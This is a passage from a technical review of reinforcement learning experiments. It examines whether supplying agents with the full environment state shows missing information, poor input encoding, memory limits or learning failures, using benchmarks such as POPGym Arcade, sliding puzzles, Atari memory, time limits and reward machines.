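With the forces removed, the two agents with memory had the same observations, yet one scored almost five times as much as the other. An experimenter who switched from the LSTM agent to TD3 with the full state would see the score rise from 1,041 to 4,092. The window agent scores even higher without the forces, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this rise that the robot needs to know them. Wang and Chen suggest that their window network reconstructs the missing information, which could explain why it does as well as an agent with the full state, but not why it does better. They don't report running the window network on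 the full state, which would show how much of its lead comes from the network itself.

Training length also matters. Without velocities and masses, the window agent averaged 975 after one million steps and 2,978 after three million. Stopping the test at one million steps would have made those inputs look far more necessary than they are.

Tao and colleagues found that network size and the number of parallel simulators could also affect performance. On Walker with only velocities, performance rose as network layers grew from 32 to 64 to 256 units, though the second increase helped less than the first. In the smallest maze, agents generally did better with 256 parallel copies of the simulator than with 64, for the same total number of steps. With more copies, the algorithm updates the network less often but on more data each time. With 128 steps per copy between updates and ten million steps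 in all, 64 copies allow about 1,220 rounds of updates, while 256 copies allow about 305, each with four times the data.

Settings such as network width and learning rate can create or hide recovery because the two inputs may need different values. The ordinary maze observation contains 12 numbers, while the full-state version contains a map of the whole maze. A network wide enough for the first may be too narrow for the second. If the experimenter tunes the settings on the ordinary observation and then swaps in the map without retuning, the full-state agent is at a disadvantage. Tao and colleagues recommend fixing general settings such as width for each environment and tuning others, such as the learning rate, separately for each algorithm.

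Tao and colleagues also blame tuning for their disagreement with POPGym, whose results suggest that memory does not help in games such as Battleship. They say studies that reached conclusions like this often used default settings without tuning them. Their Battleship also has a different rule about repeated shots, which may contribute to the disagreement, so we can't tell how much of it is due to tuning.

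### Separating memory from everything else

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these comparisons. It contains ten games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. Both versions have the same rules and reward. They also produce images of the same size and accept the same five actions, so an experimenter can use an identical network for both.

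Write J for the return after training. Their two measures are

**Observability Gap** = J(memory, full) − J(memory, partial)

**Memory Bias** = J(memory, full) − J(no memory, full)

The Observability Gap keeps the network fixed and changes the view. The Memory Bias keeps the full view fixed and adds memory to the network. Since memory has nothing to contribute when the current image is sufficient, any difference must come from side effects, such as extra parameters or harder optimization. Rearranging the two definitions gives

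J(memory, partial) = J(no memory, full) + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

An agent with memory and a partial view therefore beats a memoryless agent with a full view whenever its Memory Bias exceeds its Observability Gap. This happens in the hardest version of NoisyPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart under random disturbances. The memoryless agent scored 0.70 with the full view. An agent with a memory network called the LRU scored 0.97 with either view, so its Memory Bias is 0.27 and its Observability Gap is zero.

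Averaged over all the games, however, the Memory Bias was negative for every memory network Wang and colleagues tried. They found evidence of one possible cause, which they call value smearing. Even in fully observable games, where earlier images are irrelevant, the trained networks' value estimates depended on those images. Adding noise to a single old image could change an agent's action up to 100 steps later. Wang and colleagues say they have not established that smearing causes the negative bias.

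Wang and colleagues' main example compares two memory networks, GDN and MinGRU, whose average scores with partial views were almost the same (0.469 and 0.471). GDN's Observability Gap was 0.090 smaller, and its Memory Bias was 0.091 more negative. They infer that GDN is better at recovering the state from its history but makes learning harder in other ways.

Both differences come from the networks' scores with full views, since their scores with partial views are the same. GDN scored about 0.09 lower with full views, which makes its gap smaller and its bias more negative by that amount. GDN could have a good memory and some unrelated weakness, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or it could fail to learn some games at all, in which case a partial view can't lower its scores on them much.

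The results for individual games contain both patterns:

| Game | Network | Full view | Partial view | Observability Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hard | GDN | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| CartPole, hard | MinGRU | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Navigator, easy | GDN | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Navigator, easy | MinGRU | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

A small Observability Gap suggests good memory only when the score with the full view is high. In CartPole, the partial version shows only the velocities of the cart and pole after the first step. GDN and MinGRU both did well with the full view, and GDN lost much less when the view became partial, so its memory seems to be better there. In Navigator, the agent has to reach a treasure whose position the partial version shows only at the start. GDN again has the smaller gap, but it scored worse than MinGRU with both views and barely learned the game.

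The measures can still help in choosing a fix. Wang and colleagues varied the number of memory layers and the size of the memory in BattleShip and MineSweeper. Larger networks tended to have a smaller Observability Gap but a worse Memory Bias. Wang and colleagues suggest enlarging the memory when the gap is large and shrinking the network when the bias is strongly negative.

### What "fully observable" means in MineSweeper

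In the fully observable version of MineSweeper, the agent sees the number of adjacent mines for every square it has uncovered, but it still can't see the mines themselves. The partially observable version shows only the number under the cursor.

Wang and colleagues chose this design so that the state in the full version can be recovered from the history in the partial version. An agent that remembers every number it has uncovered can rebuild the full view, so the best possible return is the same in both versions. If the full version showed the mines, an agent in the partial version could not match that return even with perfect memory. Likewise, the full version of BattleShip shows all past hits and misses but not the ships.

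The full version is still an MDP, in the sense that the current image contains all the relevant information available to the agent. Suppose the visible numbers leave two covered squares equally likely to contain the last mine. The simulator stores the mine's location, but given what the agent can observe, uncovering either square ends the game with probability ½, and earlier observations would not change that probability. Hidden mines therefore act like random outcomes, which an MDP allows.

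In these two games, Wang and colleagues therefore use "full observability" for what Tao and colleagues call perfect memory. The design sets the information gap in the gap identity to zero, so the Observability Gap measures only how much worse the network does when it has to remember. Testing whether the agent needs a new sensor requires another run in which the agent can see the mines.

The condition holds only approximately in at least one game. In Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks, and the partial version shows each block with 50% probability at each step. Wang and colleagues calculate a 99.95% chance that a block appears at least once during its fall through 11 rows. But about one block in 250 is still unseen after eight rows, which may leave too little time to dodge it, even for an agent with perfect memory.

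### Reading the result

Full recovery means the agent with the full state reaches the best score the task allows. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2025), in *Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, report a clear case with 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Given the full state, a memoryless PPO agent reached 100% success on all of them. In one task, the robot sees a colored cube for five steps. The cube then disappears for five more steps, after which the robot has to pick the cube of the same color from a group of three, five or nine. With camera images and joint readings instead of the full state, agents with and without an LSTM both fell to near-zero success when there were five or nine colors.

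The full-state result shows that the arm can do the task and that PPO can learn it from this reward. The agents using camera images were missing little or no information, because the cube was in plain view at the start. Forgetting the color doesn't by itself explain their near-zero success rate, since a robot that forgot the color and reliably picked a cube at random would succeed about 20% of the time with five colors and 11% with nine. The full state also replaced images with numbers, which may have made the cubes easier to locate. The benchmark can supply the correct color as a separate input, so an experimenter could add it to the camera images and change nothing else. If performance then recovered, memory of the color would be the main problem.

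When extra information closes only part of the performance gap, the experimenter needs to compare the agent with the best result possible given the information it has. A Battleship agent that improves from 97 shots to 42 with perfect memory may be playing as well as that information allows, even though an agent that sees the ships needs only 17. If an agent has the full state and still falls short of the full-state optimum, something other than missing information is limiting it. In the hard version of BattleShip in POPGym Arcade, the memoryless agent's score rose from 0.07 to 0.50 with the full view, while five human players averaged 0.88 with the same view. The partial view did hurt this agent, but most of the remaining shortfall must come from how it learns or what its network can represent.

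A lack of improvement with the full state is hardest to interpret when both scores are low. In AutoEncode, the agent watches a sequence of cards and has to play it back in reverse. The full version keeps the sequence on the screen. The memoryless agent scored between 0.25 and 0.27 with either view at every difficulty, roughly what guessing among four suits would earn. Human players averaged 0.28 on the easy partial version and 0.79 on the easy full version, so seeing the sequence helps a player who knows how to use it. The agent had not learned to use it even when it was visible. Its unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the partial view is adequate, because that view would still limit the agent once it learned the game.

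By contrast, the LRU agent's 0.97 with either view of NoisyPole is good evidence that its observations and memory are sufficient for that game.

A fall means that training made worse use of the fuller input. The results for hard BattleShip from Wang and colleagues include a fall and a recovery in the same game:

| Network | Partial view | Full view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.07 | 0.50 | +0.43 |
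| LRU | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

An experimenter who tested only the memoryless agent would blame the partial view, while testing only the LRU agent might lead them to think the partial view was harmless or even helpful. Together, the four scores suggest that the LRU's memory makes up for the partial view and that both networks have trouble learning from the full board. When the score falls with the full view, the next step is to tune the full-view agent separately and train it for longer. If its score then rises above 0.60, the training setup caused the fall.

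## Missing information and badly encoded information

Access to the full state can help a failing agent in two ways. It can supply a fact that the observation lacks, such as which door the tiger is behind, or it can present a fact already in the observation in a form the agent's network can use more easily. For example, a camera image may show a cube in plain view while the network never learns to locate it. If the fact is missing, the designer has to add a sensor or accept a lower score. If it is present but hard to use, preprocessing, a different network or better training could fix the failure without another sensor.

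### What the agent could have computed

If adding a feature to the agent's input raises its performance, but the agent could have computed that feature from what it already received, then the feature added no information and the recovery shows an encoding fault. In the gap identity, such a feature doesn't change the best return possible from the history, so the whole recovery comes from the policy-class gap and the learning gaps.

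The criterion works less well in reverse. A feature that the agent could not have computed adds new information, but it may also present old information in a better form, as the full state nearly always does. It also matters whether the agent could compute the feature from the current observation or would need the whole history. A perfect-memory observation contains only information from the history, but giving it to a network without memory fixes forgetting rather than bad encoding.

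Standard information theory has no place for encoding faults. It measures how much an input X tells an observer with unlimited computing power about a quantity Y, and by that measure no processing of X can add anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited observers. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer can use, where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is

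H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

and the usable information is the drop in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In a T-maze with two lamps at the junction, each on or off at random, suppose the goal lies up when exactly one lamp is on and down otherwise. The lamps determine the goal, so they carry one bit of information about it. But a predictor that can only turn a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability can do no better than 50–50, so its usable information is zero. If we add a third input that is 1 when both lamps are on and 0 otherwise, the sum (lamp 1) + (lamp 2) − 2 × (third input) equals 1 when the goal is up and 0 when it is down. The same kind of predictor can then get as close to certainty as we like, and its usable information rises to one bit, even though the third input is computed entirely from the other two.

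A network with a hidden layer could compute the third input itself, so an encoding fault is always relative to a particular network. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. A message and its encrypted version carry the same information for an observer with unlimited computing power, but a reader can use only the unencrypted one. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, adds that training a neural network does not necessarily find the best predictor in V. For an agent, the shortfall between the trained predictor and the best one is part of the learning gap.

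Many features can be only partly computed from the agent's history. For example, two successive positions give a body's velocity, but only roughly if the positions are rounded. An experimenter can handle this by training a separate model to predict the feature from the history, then giving the agent the prediction instead of the true value. The prediction adds no information to the history, so any improvement in performance must come from better encoding or memory. If the true value improves performance further, the cause could be information missing from the history or information that the model failed to extract.

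### Predicting the state from the observations

Training a separate model to predict the simulator's state from the agent's observations can test whether the observations contain that information. The experimenter records observations together with the state and uses the recorded states as the correct answers in training. If the model predicts the state accurately on new episodes, the observations contain the information needed to infer it. If the model fails, the information may be missing, or the model may be too weak or have too little data.

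Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran this test on tasks where the answer was known in advance. Each task contains a small machine that updates its state with every symbol it receives. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the rest are random. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns the reward if it ends even. The symbols determine the state, so the agent's history contains all the information needed to work it out.

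A recurrent network trained on the correct answers predicted the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A transformer given the same symbols scored 54% on the longer parity sequences, close to chance. In a task built from the checksum rule for product barcodes, with 20 states and 10 symbols, the recurrent network learned the state poorly from 10,000 samples and perfectly from 104,000. An experimenter who had tested only the transformer, or trained the recurrent network on only 10,000 samples, might have concluded that the observations were incomplete.

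Reinforcement learning did much worse with the same type of recurrent network. The best possible success rate in parity is 75%, because an agent can always make the count even when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it doesn't. Agents trained with a simple actor-critic algorithm reached 0.66 of that optimum, about the same as random play, which wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin trained a linear classifier (a probe) to read the machine's state from the agents' internal activity, and it did no better than chance. The state could be worked out from the history, and the network could have tracked it, but training on the reward didn't teach it to.

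In another task, the machine counts modulo 5. Allchin added a symbol to each observation. The symbol named the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. With this hint, the agent reached 0.90 of the optimum. The probe beat always guessing the most common state by 38 percentage points, compared with 14 when the symbol was always random. By the criterion, the hint did not supply missing information, because the agent could have worked out the current state without it.

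The model trained on raw observations shows whether they contain the state, while the probe on the agent's internal activity shows whether its network has made the state easy to read out. Neither shows that the policy acts on the state. In a task where the sequence has to end in 1000, the probe beat always guessing the most common answer by 62 points, yet the agent earned only 0.41 of the optimum.

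To test whether a policy uses the state, Allchin edited the agent's internal activity so that the probe would read a different state, then checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to match. In a similar task, where the sequence has to end in 101, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. The policy responded more to the targeted edits than to random ones in three of the five runs. In the other two, it might still use the state through some other part of its activity. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to detect when an AI agent is about to need its memory, and presents its findings as predictive, not causal.

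### Images that may or may not contain the state

When an agent observes images, it is often unclear whether a fact is missing from them or merely hard to extract. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) trained agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as walking or catching a ball in a cup. Their method also trains the image-processing part of the network to recognize when two random crops come from the same images. On most of the 16 tasks, their image-based agent learned about as quickly as one given the simulator's state, but it lagged behind on the harder tasks.

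In an appendix, Srinivas and colleagues asked whether missing information caused the lag. The agent's input was a stack of three consecutive frames, so they trained a separate network to predict the body's state from such stacks. The prediction error was low on the tasks where the image-based agent kept up. It was higher for the running cheetah and the walker, and highest for the humanoid and the swimmer, on which image-based agents of the time made no progress. They concluded that the frames might lack some information the agent needed.

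The same pattern would appear if the frames contained the full state but in a form that was hard to extract. A network that extracts the state poorly when trained on the correct answers will extract it even less well when trained only on rewards. The bodies' states also differ in size and units, which makes the errors hard to compare across tasks. Training a larger predictor on more data would have been a useful check, because any error this removed could not have been due to missing information.

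Later results suggested that encoding mattered more. A revised version of the *CURL* paper reports that two newer methods, RAD and DrQ, surpassed CURL by dropping the extra task and training the agent on randomly altered images. When a new method does better with the same frames, those frames must already have contained the information the improvement required. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) reports that by then a wide range of methods learned from images about as efficiently as from the full state, provided the images were clean and well centered.

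Tomar and colleagues then played unrelated video behind the simulated bodies, and many of these methods struggled. Tomar and colleagues treat the video as affecting only the irrelevant parts of the image, so the difficulty lies in picking out what matters. Their agent learned to predict the reward and its next internal representation. Without the reward prediction, it began to map every image to the same representation. With a plain background, the critic's training signal had been enough to prevent this.

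### Sliding puzzles as pictures and as states

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, avoid most of the uncertainty about missing information. Their benchmark is the familiar puzzle in which eight tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid with one empty space, plus a 4 × 4 version. The tiles carry pieces of a photograph, which the agent has to restore. Each episode uses a photograph from a fixed pool. When the pool holds only one, an arrangement of tiles always produces the same image, and as long as no two pieces look alike the image determines the arrangement.

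An alternative version supplies the arrangement directly, using "one-hot" vectors (a single 1 among zeros) to show which tile is where. De Oliveira and colleagues compared the two versions using PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC, another standard algorithm) and DreamerV3, which learns a predictive model of its environment. The table shows how many million steps each needed to reach 80% success, averaged over five seeds.

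| Algorithm | Grid | State | Images, one photograph | Images, five photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 × 3 | 0.66 | 1.75 | 7.80 |
| PPO | 4 × 4 | 12.29 | 24.46 | – |
| SAC | 3 × 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| SAC | 4 × 4 | 5.09 | 8.14 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 3 × 3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| DreamerV3 | 4 × 4 | 3.68 | 2.26 | 5.81 |

PPO learned at least twice as fast from the state as from images. But on the small grid, SAC and DreamerV3 needed about twice as many steps with the state as with a single photograph. DreamerV3 was also slower with the state on the large grid. SAC was faster with the state there on average, but the 95% interval for its image result runs from about 4.5 to 11.8 million steps, so the difference could be noise.

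De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that agents given the state learned more slowly in some cases because the two versions used different networks and nothing had been tuned for the state. An experimenter who tried only PPO would see performance recover with the state, while one who tried only DreamerV3 would see it get worse. Neither result would be evidence about missing information, because the single photograph already gave the agent all the information it needed.

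Using five photographs instead of one slowed every agent, most of all PPO, although the puzzle stayed the same. PPO and SAC agents that had mastered the photographs they trained on also failed almost completely on new ones. They seem to have learned to recognize particular pictures rather than tiles in general.

Probe results from the trained image encoders were consistent with this. The more accurately a simple classifier could read the arrangement from an agent's encoder, the fewer steps that agent had needed (a correlation of −0.81). With five photographs, standard SAC had a probe accuracy of 97.6% and needed 0.91 million steps, while a variant that also learned to compress and reconstruct its images had 78.2% and needed 5.30 million. The correlation doesn't establish that better encoding caused faster learning, since an agent that solves more puzzles also gets better training signals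 for its encoder. Probe accuracy also doesn't explain all of the differences in learning speed. SAC with randomly altered images scored only about one point higher on the probe than standard SAC, but learned in less than half the steps.

### A maze in which the agent already knew its position

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) separated encoding from information by adding features that the agent could have computed. Their agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded movements and then have to reach goals on request. In the task the researchers studied most, antmaze-large, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. Its observation is 29 numbers, including its x and y coordinates.

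Sakib and colleagues first tested the description of the goal. Recent methods describe a goal by its distances from a set of landmarks, 256 of them in this maze, and learn to estimate those distances from the recorded data. The researchers instead computed the exact shortest-path distances, which should have helped if poor estimates were holding the agent back. The exact distances made no clear difference with GCIVL, an algorithm that estimates values and then favors recorded actions that turned out better than expected.

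The next test assigned each cell of the maze a code of 256 random numbers, which stayed fixed throughout training. In place of the goal's distances, the code identified the cell to reach but not how far away that cell was. Adding the code to the agent's own observation only repeated the agent's location.

| Input on antmaze-large, with GCIVL | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned goal distances | 32.2% |
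| Exact goal distances | 30.0% |
| Random code for the goal | 31.9% |
| Exact landmark distances added to the agent's state | 64.7% |
| Random code added to the agent's state | 71.5% |
| Fourier features of the agent's coordinates added | 83.9% |
| Agent's coordinates rescaled, nothing added | 7.1% |

The random code improved performance by about 40 points more when it described the agent's state than when it described the goal. When it described the goal, it worked as well as the exact distances, so the agent apparently used the goal description for little more than telling goals apart. Similarly, even adding enough noise to the exact distances to reverse the order of the distant goals lowered performance by only 6.4 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

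Fourier features are a smoother alternative that needs no map of the maze. Sakib and colleagues drew 128 random pairs of numbers (b₁, b₂) and computed

sin(2π(b₁x + b₂y)) and cos(2π(b₁x + b₂y))

for each pair. This turns two coordinates into 256 wave-like features, each of which rises and falls across the maze at its own angle and spacing.

All the features added to the state come from coordinates that the agent already had, so by the criterion the improvement is an encoding effect. The random code contains no information about the walls, yet it did at least as well as the exact landmark distances, which also reflect where the walls are. An experimenter who tried only the exact distances would have seen success rise from 30.0% to 64.7% and might have concluded that the agent lacked a map.

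The other comparisons rule out two rival explanations. Doubling the width of the policy's layers from 512 to 1,024 units lowered success by 0.4 points, so the code does not help merely by enlarging the network. Networks often train badly when some inputs vary much more than others, but the scale of the raw coordinates does not explain the failure either, because rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one cut success to 7.1%. Rescaling may have done harm because a maze cell is several coordinate units wide, and rescaling brings the input values for neighboring cells closer together.

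A state-prediction probe would have missed all of this. When Sakib and colleagues trained a network to predict distances from different goal descriptions, it scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received the raw coordinates, a random transformation of them or the learned distances. In a fixed maze the position determines every distance, so a strong enough probe can work the distances out from any description that identifies the position. They therefore measured quality without training anything. For a robot at s and a goal g, they estimated the distance between them as the shortest route through any landmark aᵢ,

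minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]

where φᵢ(g) is the distance from landmark aᵢ to the goal according to the description being tested. They then compared these estimates with the true distances.

A second algorithm in the study, CRL, reached 80.8% on the same maze with exact goal distances and the ordinary observation, and 89.9% when the exact landmark distances were added to the state. The raw coordinates were therefore quite usable with a different learning rule, and much of GCIVL's failure came from combining its rule with this encoding, as in the one-step Q-learning examples.

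The finding that exact goal distances don't help also depends on how the network receives them. Ordinarily it gets the state and the goal description as one long list. When Sakib and colleagues instead let the policy and the value network use the robot's state to select which landmark distances to attend to, the exact distances gave 63.2% and the learned ones 36.1%. The exact distances therefore contained useful information that the ordinary network wasn't using. When adding a fact brings no improvement, the cause may be the way that fact was encoded.

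It is also unclear why the position features work. Finer features may make it easier to tell apart two points on either side of a wall, which have nearly the same coordinates but require different actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because long waves keep neighboring positions similar, yet the features with the longest waves, about eight cells, worked best and the shortest worked worst. The changes to the input didn't help in a simpler maze, where coordinates already make up two of the observation's four numbers. Sakib and colleagues did not test position features on images.

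### A complete state that is hard to read

The full state can itself be badly encoded. The Atari 2600 game console has 128 bytes of memory, in which a game keeps its working variables. A single screen often leaves out some of this information, such as which way a ball is moving, and some games draw certain objects only on every other frame. An agent that reads the memory should therefore have an advantage over one that sees only a single screen.

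*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a benchmark, compared a learner that used the console's memory with four that used features computed from the screen. The memory learner beat the simplest screen features in 25 games and lost in 22. Against the best screen features, which recorded pairs of colors in different parts of the screen, it won in 20 and lost in 29. The paper suggests that the screen has structure that is hard to extract from the bits in memory. Objects that are close together in the game appear close together on the screen, but their coordinates may be stored in any two bytes of memory.

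Improvements from better screen features support this explanation. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) started from 28,672 features, each showing whether a given color appears in a given region, and added features for the relative positions of objects. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), such features allowed a learner that only takes weighted sums to do about as well in several games as DQN, a deep network that learns its own features from the screen. Because the added features were computed from the screen, they made existing information easier to use without adding any.

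Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, trained deep networks on the console's memory in the same way as DQN. Two networks received only the memory, one with two hidden layers and one with four. Two others received both the screen and the memory.

| Input and network | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, two hidden layers | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
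| Memory, four hidden layers | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Screen and memory, simple | 144 | 489 | – |
| Screen and memory, deeper | 68 | 1,700 | – |

These are the best scores from runs that fluctuated widely, so small differences mean little. But adding two hidden layers raised the memory agent's score by 79% in Breakout and nearly doubled it in Seaquest. The memory gave both networks the same information, and the larger one used it better.

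Adding the memory to the screen did not help in either game. In Seaquest, however, the memory alone supported a much higher score than the screen did, so that result does not show that the screen contained everything the agent needed. Adding the memory may not have helped because the simple combined network feeds the bytes directly into its final layer, which only computes weighted sums. A weighted sum of two bytes cannot single out the case where they are equal. If the bytes held the heights of the player's submarine and an enemy, the layer could not use them to detect when the two were level. The deeper network, which first passes the bytes through two hidden layers, did much better in Seaquest but worse in Breakout, so the final layer can't be the only problem.

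*Marti-5* (2025) trains a brain-inspired agent on the memory bytes, but still describes screens as the better input for deep reinforcement learning in most cases. *Enhancing Two-Player Performance Through Single-Player Knowledge Transfer* (2024) measured how much each byte changes during random play in ten games and found the activity spread over many bytes in some of them. The network has to learn to ignore bytes that change without affecting the task. Echchahed and Castro (2025) write in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a representation with too little information rules out the best policy, while one with too much can slow learning.

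If giving the agent the full state doesn't improve performance, the experimenter can try encoding the state differently before concluding that the observations aren't the problem. In an Atari game, the experimenter could give the agent a short list of the objects' positions and velocities instead of the 128 bytes of RAM. If the list improves performance where the bytes did not, the earlier result was due to how the state was encoded.

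## When the state leaves out what the reward depends on

Experimenters who give an agent the "full state" usually provide the physics simulation's variables, such as positions and velocities. But the code that computes the reward and ends the episode may keep other variables, such as a step counter, a list of finished subtasks or a running total of reward. An agent that doesn't observe these still lacks the full state, which includes everything that determines the reward. Its performance may then fail to recover even with complete physical information, and the experimenter may blame the learning rule for a failure caused by one missing variable.

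### Markov rewards

A reward is Markov with respect to a state if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to study which tasks a reward can express. A reward that is Markov with respect to one set of variables may no longer be Markov if some of them are removed. Episode endings need the same property, because an ending cuts off all later reward.

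Suppose an agent balances a pole and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for every step, and the episode stops after ten steps. The upright pole is worth 10 with ten steps left and 1 with one step left, even though its physical state is identical. A critic that observes only the physical state must give both moments the same value. If the upright pole appears equally often at every step of the episode, the critic will learn the average, 5.5. Any action on the first step then looks 4.5 better than expected, and any action on the last step looks 4.5 worse.

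To test whether a missing variable causes the failure, the experimenter adds it to the agent's input and changes nothing else. To find candidates, the experimenter can list every variable that the reward and termination code uses. In a simulator, the experimenter can also check the reward without training, by restoring the same physical state after two different histories, taking the same action, and comparing the rewards. If the reward has no random component and the next state is the same both times, different rewards show that the reward isn't Markov with respect to the physical state.

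### Time left

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small task in which the clock changes the best action. In state A the agent can stay, which pays nothing, or jump to state B, which pays 1. State B has no exit and costs 1 per step. With a limit of ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. Jumping at once returns −8. An agent with neither a clock nor memory can do no better than stay in A forever and earn 0. (With a limit of two steps, jumping on a coin toss would average 0.25, a small exception to the paper's claim that staying is best for any limit above one.)

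The agent observes the full physical state, which is whether it is in A or B. Adding the time left to its observation raises its return from 0 to 1. In the gap identity, this difference is a policy-class gap, because an agent with memory could count its own steps. If the time limit varied unpredictably between episodes, counting would not be enough, and part of the loss would become an information gap.

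Another of their tasks fails for a different reason. On a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move costs 1, staying put is free, and the episode ends after three steps. The best policy doesn't need a clock: walk to a goal if one is within reach, and otherwise stay. But one-step Q-learning without a clock doesn't find it. Except right next to a goal, a third of the agent's moves from any cell come on the last step, when nothing follows. On the other two thirds, the update adds the value of the next cell. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned value is therefore

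v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × (value of the best neighboring cell)

Starting from 49 beside the larger goal, this gives 31.3 two moves away, 19.7 three moves away and 12.0 four moves away. An agent four moves away can't reach the goal in time, so it loses about 3 by walking toward it, yet the learned values make it walk. Adding a clock to the state fixes this by separating updates made at different times. A Monte Carlo method also fixes it, because it never uses the estimated value of an unreachable cell. The recovery from adding a clock here comes entirely from closing the learning gap.

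Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time, as one number between −1 and 1, to PPO's input on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. This improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent without the time input often did as well at first, then leveled off as it became good enough to reach the time limit more often. Without discounting, that agent's performance often collapsed completely.

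How much a missing clock matters depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the value stays between 95 and 100 for the first 700 steps, so a single estimate is nearly right for most of the episode. Without discounting, the value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1. If adding a clock changes nothing, the discount factor may be hiding the problem, or the observations may already indicate the time, for instance through the distance a robot has traveled.

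Recovery after adding a clock can also mislead, because the time limit may not have caused the failure. Pardo and colleagues point out that if every episode starts in the same place and nothing is random, a policy can choose its actions from the time alone. The clock would then help an agent with poor observations memorize a sequence of moves. Randomizing the starting states makes such memorization much harder.

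### An errand in two steps

Tasks with several stages raise the same problem. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. The agent's state is its position on a grid, which doesn't show whether it has the coffee.

A simplified version of the building is a row of five cells numbered 0 to 4, with the coffee in cell 0, the office in cell 4 and the agent starting in cell 2. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while reaching the office without coffee does nothing. With γ = 0.9, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 if the agent has the coffee, since it delivers on its second move. Without the coffee, delivery takes six moves and the value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The best move from cell 2 is right if the agent has the coffee and left if it doesn't, so a policy that always makes the same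 move in the same cell never delivers. A policy that turns around at the ends and moves left or right with equal probability elsewhere eventually delivers, with an average return of about 0.15.

A reward machine is an automaton that tracks this kind of progress. It has a finite set of states, moves between them when certain events occur, and determines the reward. The errand needs two states, "no coffee" and "coffee", plus an end state. Reaching cell 0 moves the machine from "no coffee" to "coffee", and reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1 only if the machine is in "coffee". The reward is Markov with respect to position and machine state together, but not position alone. Adding the machine's state to the input lets an agent without memory obtain the full 0.59.

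When the agent doesn't observe the whole physical state either, the machine must also track relevant physical information missing from the observation. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) follows earlier work in calling a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. Once the agent is given a perfect machine's state, the rest of the history can't help it further.

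An ordinary reward machine can't represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a cell. It also can't represent noisy rewards, because its outputs are fixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the definition to include noisy rewards.

In the experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, every method receives the machine's state, including the baseline, so the results don't measure the benefit of adding it. They do show that adding it may not be enough. In one task, a simulated cheetah earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. DDPG, a standard algorithm, received the machine's state but still did no better than random after 30 million steps. The researchers' method also used each real step to work out what would have happened in every other machine state, and it averaged about nine laps per episode.

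### Rewards that depend on earlier rewards

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each of several goals at every step, and a utility function combines the totals. If that function is not a weighted sum, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two goals, where utility is the smaller of the two total rewards. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way, where the agent chooses between a final reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). An agent that knows its first reward can choose the other one and always get a utility of 4, while an agent that doesn't know it will choose correctly half the time, for an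 average of 2.

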